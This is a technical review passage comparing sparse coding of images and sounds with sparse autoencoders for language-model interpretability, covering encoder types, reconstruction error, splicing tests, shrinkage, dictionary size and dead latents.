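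With ReLU or JumpReLU, the region where a latent is active is one side of a flat boundary, however long training lasts. A latent can therefore detect one concept and nothing else only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others, a condition d₃ did not meet.

TopK keeps only the k largest latents, so the region where a latent is active also depends on the other latents. Suppose each encoder row equals its dictionary element, there are no offsets and k = 1. The latent for d₃ is then active wherever x is closer in angle to d₃ than to d₁ or d₂. Since d₁ is at 0°, d₃ at about 53° and d₂ at 90°, this region is a wedge from about 27° to 72°. This encoder solves the earlier example at every strength. In more dimensions, the regions are unions of pyramid-like cones. TopK therefore suits concepts that differ in direction, but its fixed k poorly suits concepts that need different numbers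 of latents.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these assumptions on artificial clusters of points, with each cluster standing for a concept. In two dimensions, a straight line could not separate some clusters near the origin from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified a separable cluster perfectly (F1 of 1) but reached at most 0.5 on one that was not. TopK did about equally well on both, but not especially well on either. A second dataset had clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 or 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, whereas the others used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

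They also built an encoder, SpaDE, to avoid both problems. It measures the distance from the activation to each of a set of learned points and turns these distances into non-negative coefficients that add up to 1, many of them exactly zero. It identified both test clusters in the plane perfectly. On DINOv2 activations for ten classes of images, its best latents matched the classes more closely than the other encoders' best latents did.

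Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that these tests favour SpaDE because they use concepts that exclude one another. In superposition, several features are present at once, but SpaDE's coefficients must total 1, so giving weight to a second feature takes weight from the first. The experiments show that an encoder restricts which concepts a single latent can isolate, but not that the concepts in a language model are arranged like these clusters.

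### Choosing one element at a time

Matching pursuit is an older search method that lies between ISTA and a single pass. It chooses the element that best matches the data, subtracts that element's contribution, and repeats on what is left. For x = (1.2, 1.6), the inner products with d₁, d₂ and d₃ are 1.2, 1.6 and 2, so it chooses d₃ with coefficient 2. It stops after this one step because nothing is left, and the coefficient is not shrunk.

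In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) build an autoencoder, MP-SAE, that uses a fixed number of matching pursuit steps as its encoder and trains the dictionary through them. Each step uses a linear map to compare the dictionary elements with a vector, but that vector depends on the earlier choices, so the whole encoder can detect features that no single linear map can.

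After each step, the leftover error is perpendicular to the element just chosen, so the next choice tends to describe something new. Costa and colleagues argue that this suits hierarchies, in which a general concept such as "animal" comes first and the difference between kinds of animal comes next. They tested it on an artificial hierarchy of 20 concepts. Eleven were general, and three of those had three specific concepts each below them. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders mixed the specific concepts with the general ones. MP-SAE recovered both levels as long as the specific concepts did not overlap too much.

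On four image and image–text models, MP-SAE explained more variance than other autoencoders with similar numbers of active latents. Its dictionary elements overlapped more overall, but those active together overlapped less. In CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in one space, most latents of standard SAEs responded only to images or only to captions, while many MP-SAE latents responded to both. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports better reconstruction with MP-SAE in small experiments on handwritten digits.

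The number of steps can also change after training, since an additional step never increases the error. A TopK autoencoder, by contrast, can get worse when k differs from its training value.

Matching pursuit can choose the wrong elements because it never revises a choice. Suppose x = 2d₁ + d₃ = (2.6, 0.8). The matches with d₁, d₂ and d₃ are 2.6, 0.8 and 2.2, so it chooses d₁ with coefficient 2.6, which is too large because it includes part of d₃. The remainder is (0, 0.8), which matches d₂ better than d₃. The final code, 2.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, reconstructs x exactly but uses d₂ instead of d₃. ISTA with a small penalty would choose the correct pair, whose coefficients add up to 3 rather than 3.4. Barin-Pacela and colleagues make this objection in general form, and add that choosing elements one after another makes poor use of parallel hardware.

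One of Costa and colleagues' MP-SAE training runs on DINOv2 processed about 25 billion activations in total over 50 passes through the same images, so a step-by-step search is feasible at the scale of SAE training if it needs few steps. They do not claim that MP-SAE is the best design, and they expect it to be less suited to data without a hierarchy.

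## What the reconstruction error means

An image model treats the reconstruction error as Gaussian noise. Whatever the elements fail to reproduce then has the same status as film grain.

One measure of the error is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the data divided by the squared length of the error. For the data point (3, 4) and its reconstruction (2.7, 3.6), the ratio is 25/0.25 = 100, or 20 decibels. Another measure is the likelihood, the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. Its negative base-2 logarithm is the number of bits needed to transmit the data with that model.

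Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, report such a figure for speech, using the same kind of model as for image patches. They cut recordings of one speaker into segments of 64 samples and fitted a dictionary of 128 elements. The learned dictionary used 2.19 bits per sample and a standard Fourier dictionary of the same size used 3.86, a difference of about 107 bits per segment.

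In sparse coding of sensory input, the reconstruction only helps the modeller choose a dictionary, and its accuracy is not part of the claim about the brain. If simple cells signal coefficients, later areas receive those coefficients, and no area has to compute the reconstruction Da. Carlson, Ming and DeWeese (2012), in *Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus*, compressed each stretch of sound from 6,400 numbers to 200 before fitting the dictionary, so their reconstruction error did not include what the compression removed. They judged the dictionary by whether its elements resembled receptive fields recorded in the midbrain and higher auditory areas.

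### The splicing test

An activation is not a noisy measurement of something else. The next layer computes with all of it, including the part that the reconstruction misses, so the error may contain information the network needs. Researchers test this by splicing the reconstruction into the network:

1. They run the network on some text up to the layer in question.
2. They replace the activation x by the reconstruction x̂.
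3. They run the remaining layers as usual and measure how well the network predicts the next token.

The usual measure of prediction is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the loss is 3.0 normally, 10.0 when the researcher sets the activation to zero, and 3.35 with the reconstruction. The share of the loss recovered is then

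(10.0 − 3.35)/(10.0 − 3.0) = 6.65/7 = 95%

With natural logarithms, a loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 20 for the correct token, and a loss of 3.35 to 1 in 28. This may be a large drop in performance for a language model, though it looks small. The percentage is high mainly because the baseline is so bad, since a loss of 10 corresponds to 1 in 22,000. If the baseline loss were 5, the same reconstruction would recover only 82.5%.

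Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, therefore proposed a different scale. A language model's loss falls as its developers use more computation to train it, so the spliced model's loss can be expressed as the amount of training computation that would produce a model with the same loss. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and reconstructed activations from five sixths of the way through GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure, but the spliced GPT-4's loss only matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

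More recently, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) spliced reconstructions into three open models and reported the losses themselves instead of training equivalents, in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*

| Model | Normal loss (bits) | Loss with reconstruction (bits) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.19 | 7.39 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.94 | 6.41 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 0.91 |

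The increase of 0.35 in the example above equals 0.50 bits. Gemma's loss rises by about that much, and Llama's by nearly twice as much. These numbers are not directly comparable with other published losses. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mixed every prediction equally with a uniform guess, which keeps the loss bounded but tends to hide differences. They also kept a fixed number of the largest latents per token, even for autoencoders trained without that rule, which may have made some reconstructions worse.

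### Small errors with large effects

Squared error weights every direction equally, but some directions affect later layers more than others. Suppose the activation is (10, 1) and later layers use only the second number. The reconstruction (10, 0) has a squared error of 1, even though it erases the only number those layers use. The reconstruction (8, 1) preserves that number but has a squared error of 4, so training an autoencoder on squared error would favor (10, 0).

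Within one family of autoencoders, squared error nevertheless predicts the rise in loss well. Gao and colleagues varied only dictionary size and found a regular relation between the two. The relation differed for other types of encoder. At the same squared error, TopK autoencoders damaged GPT-2's predictions less than the alternatives did.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, recount Gurnee's finding that replacing activations with their reconstructions raises the loss more than random changes of equal length. In two follow-up studies, this excess disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activations. A plausible explanation is that purely random changes fall mostly along directions in which activations hardly vary and to which later layers are not very sensitive. If so, autoencoder errors are no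 worse than other changes that resemble natural variation, but they are worse than their length alone suggests.

### Training on the network's output

To preserve the network's predictions, one can train the autoencoder on how much it changes them. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) inserted the autoencoder into a frozen network and replaced the squared error in the autoencoder's training objective with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the modified network's predicted probabilities are from the original ones. They kept the sparsity penalty.

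On GPT-2 Small, the new autoencoders increased the loss less than 45% as much as ordinary ones with the same number of active latents. Braun and colleagues also compared three autoencoders that damaged predictions by similar amounts.

| Training objective (plus sparsity) | Active latents per token | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 0.144 |
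| KL divergence and squared error at later layers | 36.8 | 0.125 |

More than half of the latents in the ordinary code were therefore unnecessary for predictions of this quality. Neither larger dictionaries nor more training data noticeably improved the ordinary autoencoders. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

The spliced network may reach the right prediction through different computations from the original network's. Training with KL divergence alone left the activations at later layers much further from the originals than ordinary training did. The third objective in the table adds the squared errors at later layers to prevent this, and it brought the activations there about as close to the originals as ordinary training did.

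End-to-end training also makes the splicing test less informative, because the autoencoder was trained on it. Braun and colleagues consider this objection and reply that explanations are better when they account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimize for that directly. But a good score is then no longer independent evidence that the dictionary has found the network's features. The match at later layers is a partial check, though only for the version that was not trained to produce it.

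Later work reduced the computation the procedure needs. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) describes ordinary training followed by a short period of training on both squared error and KL divergence. A weight α on the divergence, recalculated for every batch, makes the two terms equal. If the squared error is 0.2 and the divergence is 0.05, α is 4. This improved results slightly more than full end-to-end training did, while keeping most of the savings in computation. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead adapts the language model to the autoencoder. This may reduce the damage from splicing, but the dictionary then describes an altered model.

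### Coefficients that are too small

Part of the error is shrinkage, which lowered the coefficient for (3, 4) from 5 to 4.5 when λ = 1. The shortfall for a single active element is always λ/2, so weak features lose a larger share of their strength. At λ = 1, a feature with a true strength of 5 loses 10%, one with a strength of 1 loses half, and one with a strength of 0.5 or less gets a coefficient of zero.

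Tibshirani described this property of the absolute-value (L1) penalty in 1996. Olshausen and Field's log(1 + a²) penalty shrinks large coefficients less and would give about 4.8 in this example. The difference is unimportant for a theory of receptive fields, where only the shape of the elements matters. In a network, a spliced reconstruction with shrunken coefficients passes weakened features to the next layer. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that this can lower the loss recovered.

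*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) measures shrinkage by finding the factor that minimizes the squared error when every reconstruction is multiplied by it. Comparing lengths is not enough, because an imperfect reconstruction is shorter than the data on average even when its coefficients are unbiased. In the example the factor is 5/4.5, or 1.11. The paper reports its inverse, γ, which is 0.9 here, and γ = 1 means no shrinkage. In a one-layer language model, γ was below 1 for ordinary autoencoders and fell further as the penalty increased.

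The gated autoencoder in that paper removes the bias by using one part of the encoder to determine which latents are active and another to set their values, and applying the penalty only to the first part. The gated autoencoder's γ was close to 1. Wright and Sharkey had earlier proposed keeping the ordinary autoencoder and learning a correction factor for each latent. TopK autoencoders need no penalty, and JumpReLU autoencoders usually penalize the number of active latents instead of the sum of their coefficients, so the penalty doesn't depend on the coefficients' size.

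Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by fixing the set of active latents for each activation and refitting their values, kept non-negative, to minimize the squared error. The values rose on average in ReLU autoencoders but not in TopK ones. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that the same refitting raised the values by nearly a quarter on average with the L1 penalty and closed 91% of that autoencoder's reconstruction gap. TopK values again showed no average change. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, refitting closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. Shrinkage therefore explains some of TopK's advantage, and the rest presumably comes from a better choice of dictionary or active latents.

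### Structure in what remains

Part of the reconstruction error can be predicted from the activation, which would be impossible if the error were noise. Engels and colleagues fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on another 97,000. Depending on the autoencoder, the regressions explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector. For most autoencoders, they explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Large dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones.

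A missing feature would produce a linearly predictable error. If the dictionary lacks an element for some direction u, and u is perpendicular to all its elements, the error contains the component of the activation x along u, which is a linear function of x. Shrinkage would also produce a linearly predictable error, because an error of 0.1x is a scaled copy of the activation. Engels and colleagues checked for shrinkage because the reconstructions for the Gemma models were about 10% shorter than the activations. Shrinkage alone would make the predicted error point exactly along the activation, with a cosine of 1, but the cosine was about 0.5. The shorter length also doesn't necessarily indicate shrinkage, because unbiased reconstructions would be 10% shorter if the error made up 19% of the activations' average squared length.

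In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the part of the error that a linear function cannot predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. The linear part shrank. In other layers, the nonlinear part also declined somewhat. Engels and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear part mostly does not consist of features that a larger dictionary would learn.

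The other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. New autoencoders trained on each part of the error left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear part and 54% for the linear part. The latents from the nonlinear part were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are small. A step-by-step search for better codes reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so the amortization gap doesn't seem to be the main source of the nonlinear part. Both parts raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless.

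Dorrell approaches the question from the loss function and derives which features an optimal dictionary can leave in the error. Take a missing feature that accounts for one direction of the error. Let s be its strength minus its average strength, let v be the variance of s, and let θ be the angle between the feature's direction and some dictionary element. With λ as defined in the first section, the dictionary can be optimal only if

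(λ/2v) × (smallest s) ≤ −cos θ ≤ (λ/2v) × (largest s)

where the smallest and largest values are over the data points on which the element's coefficient is zero.

Suppose λ = 0.2 and the missing feature has strength 1 on 10% of tokens and 0 on the rest. Then s is 0.9 or −0.1, and v is 0.09. If the feature occurs independently of the element, the condition is −0.11 ≤ −cos θ ≤ 1, so the feature can remain in the error as long as its cosine with the element is at most 0.11. If the cosine were larger, the element could reduce the loss by reconstructing part of the feature.

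Now suppose the element represents "dog" and the missing feature is "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so s is always −0.1 on those tokens. Both limits are now −0.11, and the cosine must be exactly 0.11. The range shrinks to a single value because the "dog" coefficient is above zero on every labrador token, so it can move either way there without becoming negative. Dorrell concludes that an optimal dictionary with a "dog" element must mix the "labrador" direction into that element, even if the two directions were perpendicular. Features that a dictionary is too small to include can therefore alter the elements it does learn, as well as adding to the error.

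Dorrell shows that adding an element cannot lower the loss once the error on every data point has length λ/2 or less. In the example with x = (3, 4) and λ = 1, no feature is missing, yet the error (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5. This is exactly the limit, so an extra element would not help.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they assume that the encoder finds the best sparse code. A real encoder can leave features in the error for other reasons. Dorrell took an autoencoder trained on GPT-2's activations on web text, applied it to other kinds of text, and found the clearest violations of the conditions in computer code, among latents for whitespace. The dictionary had left out structure that would have been worth representing for computer code.

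### When a reconstruction can stand in for the model

Splicing measures the damage on a sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ask whether such measurements can support a guarantee about the original model's loss on new text from the same source. They first record which latents become active on a calibration sample and restrict the reconstruction to this pool. With a chosen probability, the following bound then holds:

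model's loss ≤ loss with reconstruction + average change in loss + Δ × mismatch + sampling margin

The mismatch is the share of new texts that need a latent outside the pool, and Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. At layer 30, the first three terms add up to 7.17 bits (6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049). With 10,000 test sequences, the sampling margin raises the bound to 7.92 bits.

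Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count the bound as informative if it is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for Llama. The table shows the bound without its sampling margin, as it would be with unlimited test data. It also shows how often the original and spliced models agreed on the most likely next token.

| Llama-3-8B layer | Loss with reconstruction | Same top prediction | Bound with unlimited data |
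|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 12 | 12.13 | 14.7% | 19.32 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

Layers 20 and 30 pass and the other two fail, but the standard is very lenient. At layer 20, the spliced model's most likely token differs from the original model's almost two thirds of the time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that testing the model directly gives a tighter bound on its loss. Their bound is meant to show whether the reconstruction preserves enough to support any guarantee. For a researcher deciding whether to trust a dictionary, the increase in loss and the rate of agreement are more useful than whether a layer passes. All of these numbers describe the reconstruction as a whole, not individual latents.

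Reconstructions fail at early layers because they are already noticeably off and the next one or two layers greatly amplify the discrepancy. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found this at layers 4 and 8 by following each spliced activation through the next layers and comparing the resulting predictions with the original ones after every layer. When the splice was at layer 24 or later, the discrepancy started small and hardly grew. But in GPT-2 Small the bound was nearly the same at every depth, so late layers are not always safer for splicing in a reconstruction.

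## How large the dictionaries are and why some elements go unused

A larger dictionary usually leaves a smaller reconstruction error, so the error depends on how many elements the researcher chose to fit. Dictionary sizes differ greatly between the two fields. Olshausen and Field fitted 192 elements to image patches in 1996. Fang, Mudigonda and colleagues fitted 256 to smaller patches in *Learning and Inference in Sparse Coding Models with Langevin Dynamics* (2022). Dictionaries for language models reached tens of millions of elements in 2024.

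| | Elements | Data dimensions | Ratio | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olshausen and Field, 1996 | 192 | 256 pixels | 0.75 | 400,000 patches from ten photographs |
| Fang and colleagues, 2022 | 256 | 64 pixels | 4 | patches of natural scenes |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | 512 to 131,072 | 512 | 1 to 256 | 8 billion activations |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | 1, 4 and 34 million | unpublished | perhaps 83 to 2,833 | text much like Claude 3 Sonnet's own training data |
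| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | 16 million | unpublished | unknown | 40 billion tokens |

The ratios for Claude 3 Sonnet are an outsider's guess. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* calculates them by assuming 12,000 dimensions, as in GPT-3, but suggests that 8,200 may be more accurate, which would raise all the ratios by nearly half.

Researchers who compare methods need many training runs, so they often use much smaller dictionaries. Barin-Pacela and colleagues (2026) fitted 16,384 elements to activations from Gemma 2 2B. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) recommends 4,096 elements for artificial activations with 768 dimensions.

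### What determines the size

Modellers have two reasons to use an overcomplete dictionary for images. V1 has far more cells than there are nerve fibres bringing it signals from the eyes. Images also vary, and a larger dictionary covers the possible edges more finely, though the improvement slows as the dictionary grows. Neither reason determines exactly how many elements to use.

A dictionary for a language model would ideally have as many latents as the model has features, but nobody knows that number. In practice, the available compute determines the dictionary's size. Training a sparse autoencoder takes compute proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so Templeton and colleagues looked for the combination with the lowest loss at each amount of compute. The lowest loss fell roughly as a power of the compute, and the best number of latents grew somewhat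 faster than the best number of steps.

Gao and colleagues fitted a similar law for GPT-4, with C as the computation spent on the autoencoder:

normalized squared error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

Here C is the amount of computation, expressed as a fraction of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Using ten times as much computation reduces the second term by about 18%, but the 0.09 stays the same. Gao and colleagues suggest that unstructured noise in the activations could explain a constant term like this.

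Gao and colleagues also doubt that this is the right way to choose a size. Unlike a language model, which is used for its predictions, a sparse autoencoder is used for its latents, and a larger dictionary can reach a lower error just by having more elements to choose from. They therefore also trained autoencoders until the error stopped improving. The number of tokens this took grew as the number of latents to the power 0.65 for GPT-4 and 0.6 for GPT-2. With the GPT-4 exponent, ten times as many latents need about 4.5 times as many tokens, and therefore about 45 times as much computation. If the number of active latents per token stays fixed, the average latent is then active on fewer than half as many training tokens as before. They point out that this trend can't continue forever, because each latent would eventually have almost nothing to learn from.

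Templeton and colleagues studied dictionary size by taking concepts that the language model must know and checking which had their own latents. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt naming each concept, and looked at the five most active latents. Sonnet described these latents, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. Common concepts nearly always had a latent, while rare ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had about an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of latents still in use. The largest dictionary had about 12 million latents in use, so its threshold was slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens. By extrapolation, a dictionary would need about a billion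 latents in use to have an even chance of representing a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

Even 34 million latents were too few to include one for every concept the model knew. Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. The reconstruction can still represent a concept that lacks its own latent by combining broader ones. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

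About 22 million of the 34 million latents were never active in a test on 10 million tokens, even though the dictionary was too small to cover everything the model had learned.

### Elements that shrink away in an image model

Image models can also have unused elements, and Fang and colleagues treat them as information about the right dictionary size. Most sparse coding programs use only the most probable code for each patch. Shrinkage biases that code's coefficients towards zero, so the programs have to limit the elements' lengths. Fang and colleagues instead add random noise to the search, a procedure called Langevin dynamics, which produces many codes for each patch, each in proportion to its probability. Averaging the dictionary updates over these codes removes the bias, so the lengths can be left free. The length of an element that doesn't help explain the data then shrinks towards zero.

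Their prior sets each coefficient to exactly zero with probability 1 − π and otherwise draws it from an exponential distribution. They first tested the program on artificial images made of horizontal and vertical bars, with twice as many elements as bars. With π fixed, half the elements shrank to almost nothing and the rest contained each bar exactly once. When the program also learned π, it kept the surplus elements as second copies of the bars and halved π.

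A little more than half of the 256 elements kept a significant length on 8 × 8 patches of natural scenes, with π fixed at 0.5. Fang and colleagues present this as a way to determine the number of elements from the data.

Their next experiment makes that number look less informative. They let the program learn π for dictionaries of several sizes, and π fell as the dictionaries grew, so that the average number of active elements per patch (π times the number of elements) stayed nearly constant. If the images determine how many elements are active, then the number of elements used when π is fixed depends on the value chosen for π. For example, 130 elements at π = 0.5 have 65 active on average, but at π = 0.25 it would take 260 elements to have 65 active, more than the entire dictionary. The correct π for natural scenes is unknown, so a learned value can't be checked against it as it could in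 the bars test.

The constant number is also surprising because Olshausen found in 2013 that larger dictionaries need fewer active elements per image, as their elements take on more specific and varied shapes. Fang and colleagues suggest that the earlier study may have biased learning by using only the single best code for each image, and that their own prior, which assumes independent coefficients, may keep the advantage of a large dictionary from appearing.

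### How a latent dies

In a sparse autoencoder, unused latents usually result from the way the encoder learns. Consider a ReLU latent with encoder weights (0.6, 0.8) and offset −4, and set the shared offset b to zero. For x = (3, 4), the weighted sum is 5, so the latent's output is 5 − 4 = 1. It can die as follows:

1. While the latent is active, each update raises or lowers its output. The output goes down whenever the element's inner product with the leftover error is less than λ/2, which happens when other latents already explain most of the same structure.
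2. Repeated updates of this kind lower the offset, say to −6. The total for x is now 5 − 6 = −1, and ReLU turns it into 0.
3. Suppose the total is negative for every activation in the data. A small change to the encoder weights or the offset then leaves the output at zero, so it has no effect on the loss. A change to the element has no effect either, because its coefficient is zero.
4. The gradient for all of the latent's own weights is therefore zero, and training stops changing them. Only a change in b could make the latent active again.

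TopK has no sparsity penalty, but a latent that is never among the k largest gets no gradient either.

Elements are less likely to go unused in sparse coding, because it has no encoder that can keep them switched off. An element with a coefficient of zero gets no update in either method, but the search in sparse coding compares every element with each new data point, so an element becomes active as soon as it matches the leftover error well enough.

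The unused elements in the Langevin experiment have almost no length. Their coefficients hardly affect the reconstruction, so the sampling procedure keeps making them nonzero at about the rate set by π. These elements still receive updates and could grow if they matched something the others missed. A dead latent, by contrast, has an element of normal length and a coefficient that is always zero.

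The published shares of dead latents vary widely. Both studies in this table count a latent as dead if it is inactive for 10 million tokens.

| | Latents | Dead | Still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| Gao and colleagues | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

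The autoencoder for GPT-4 had half as many latents as the largest one for Sonnet, but more of them were in use. The language models and the encoders also differed, so the training methods may not be the only reason for this.

Ten million tokens is a short test for very large dictionaries. If a concept occurs on average once in 12 million tokens, independently each time, a sample of 10 million has about a 43% chance of not containing it. A latent for such a concept could be counted as dead even though it works.

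### Bringing latents back

At intervals during training, Bricken and colleagues resampled latents that had been inactive for many steps, resetting their encoder weights to match data points that the autoencoder represented badly. A reset latent is active on at least those points, so it receives gradients again.

Gao and colleagues added an auxiliary loss. The program marks a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. For each activation, it then does the following:

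1. It computes the leftover error e = x − x̂ of the ordinary reconstruction.
2. It selects the dead latents with the largest values for this activation, typically 512 of them, and forms the weighted sum ê of their elements.
3. It adds ‖e − ê‖² to the training loss, usually with a weight of 1/32.

The dead latents don't contribute to x̂, but they now receive a gradient that trains them to reproduce what the working latents fail to reconstruct. This adds only about 10% to the computation needed for training.

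Gao and colleagues also initialized each latent's encoder weights as a copy of its dictionary element, so that the latent at first responds to inputs the element can help reconstruct. In their tests on GPT-2, where they trained a dictionary of 2 million elements, up to 90% of latents died without any remedy. With either or both remedies, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally fell. Combining the two produced most of the improvement. They also observed informally that lower learning rates helped.

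### Failed training or surplus capacity

A dead latent could mean that training failed to use an element that would have been useful, which calls for better training. It could also mean that the dictionary already had enough elements and should be made smaller.

Large dictionaries are still far from the size at which extra elements would stop lowering the loss. Dorrell's result in the previous section shows that an extra element cannot help once the error on every data point has length λ/2 or less. Templeton and colleagues used λ = 5, so the limit is 2.5, or 6.25 when squared. They scaled the activations so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. If Sonnet has 8,200 dimensions, the squared limit is less than 0.1% of that average. Templeton and colleagues report only that their dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, so there was almost certainly plenty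 left for the dead latents to explain.

But adding elements can keep lowering the loss even after every feature of the network has one. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an unlimited dictionary with one active element per token reconstructs everything perfectly but reveals no structure. An element can therefore lower the loss without describing anything more about the network.

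To tell the explanations apart, a researcher could revive the dead latents, keep the number of active latents per token the same, and test the dictionary on new text against a list of concepts chosen in advance. If training had failed, the error should now be lower and some of the missing concepts should have their own latents. If the dictionary had surplus capacity, the revived latents should die again or duplicate existing ones, like the extra bars in the Langevin experiment.

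The evidence so far mostly favours failed training. The missing London boroughs show that there were still concepts to learn even though most latents were dead. The number of working latents also kept rising with dictionary size, from 1 million to 2.7 million to 12 million. If the cause were surplus capacity, that number should have levelled off. The share of dead latents in GPT-2's dictionary also changed greatly with the training method, although the data stayed the same.

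Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use artificial activations with a known set of 16,384 features, four times the number of latents in their autoencoders. The rarest features are present in about 1 in 2,000 samples, or roughly 100,000 times during training, so they are not too rare to learn. Some latents still died in one design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, when few latents could be active at once. This design requires each nested group of latents to reconstruct the data on its own. An auxiliary loss adapted to the design reduced the number of dead latents but did not eliminate them.

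## What happens to the elements as the dictionary grows

As a dictionary grows, its elements usually become narrower, and a larger dictionary rarely keeps the elements of a smaller one unchanged. In image dictionaries, each element covers a smaller range of edges, and in sparse autoencoders, each latent responds to a smaller range of tokens. These changes look alike but can have different causes.

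### Finer coverage of edges

Because edges vary continuously, many added elements fill gaps between existing ones. The arrows of length 1 at any angle in a plane can again serve as an example, now with K elements evenly spaced around the full circle and no negative coefficients. If each code may use only one element, the squared error is largest for an arrow halfway between two neighbouring elements, 180°/K from each, where it equals sin²(180°/K). If the code may use both neighbours, it reproduces this arrow exactly, with coefficients that add up to 1/cos(180°/K).

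| Elements K | Worst squared error with one element | Sum of coefficients with two elements |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 1.41 |
| 8 | 15% | 1.08 |
| 16 | 3.8% | 1.02 |
| 64 | 0.24% | 1.001 |

Each doubling of K cuts the error to about a quarter. A dedicated element for the halfway arrow would need a coefficient of 1, so it would reduce the sparsity penalty by about 8% at K = 8 and about 0.1% at K = 64. The gain from adding elements shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, and no value of K corresponds to a number of things in the data.

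Real edges vary in at least four ways: horizontal position, vertical position, orientation and scale. Halving the spacing between elements in all four takes 2⁴ = 16 times as many elements. If the error is proportional to the square of the spacing, as it is on the circle, this only cuts the error to a quarter.

### One edge, moved and turned

If most elements are copies of one pattern, a program could learn that pattern once. Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2018), in *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images*, built a model that makes every element by stretching a single pattern vertically and horizontally, rotating it, and shifting it in two directions, by amounts drawn at random for each element. The program then searches for a sparse code in the usual way. To learn, it passes the reconstruction error back through the transformations and adjusts the shared pattern.

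The model was trained on 5,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, each 32 × 32 pixels. The pattern started as random values and became a striped edge detector. At dictionary sizes from 500 to 4,000, the model needed about half as many coefficients as conventional sparse coding to reach the same error on new images. It could learn the pattern from as few as 100 images.

Part of this advantage comes from the shortage of data. With only 5,000 images, the conventional dictionary of 2,000 elements already contained many copies of whole training images, so more data would probably narrow the gap. Bergstra and colleagues also had to supply the right transformations in advance. But the experiment shows how repetitive a large image dictionary is, since one learned pattern replaced thousands of separately learned ones.

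Conventional sparse coding also returns its elements in no particular order, so nothing in the code shows which two are neighbours. Chen and colleagues recovered the order from P, the linear map they had trained on video. With 4,000 elements for patches of 20 × 20 pixels, P turns the code aₜ of each frame into 200 numbers, so that

Paₜ ≈ ½Paₜ₋₁ + ½Paₜ₊₁

A smoothly moving edge activates one element after another, so elements that often follow one another get similar columns in P. Chen and colleagues took the 500 elements that best fitted a simple description of an edge and found the nine nearest neighbours of each. Neighbours found using P were more alike in length and orientation than neighbours found by comparing pixels.

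### One latent becomes several

In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller dictionary. Dorrell cites an example from Bricken and colleagues in which one latent in a smaller dictionary was active on base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, separate latents covered digits, letters, and ASCII characters in base64.

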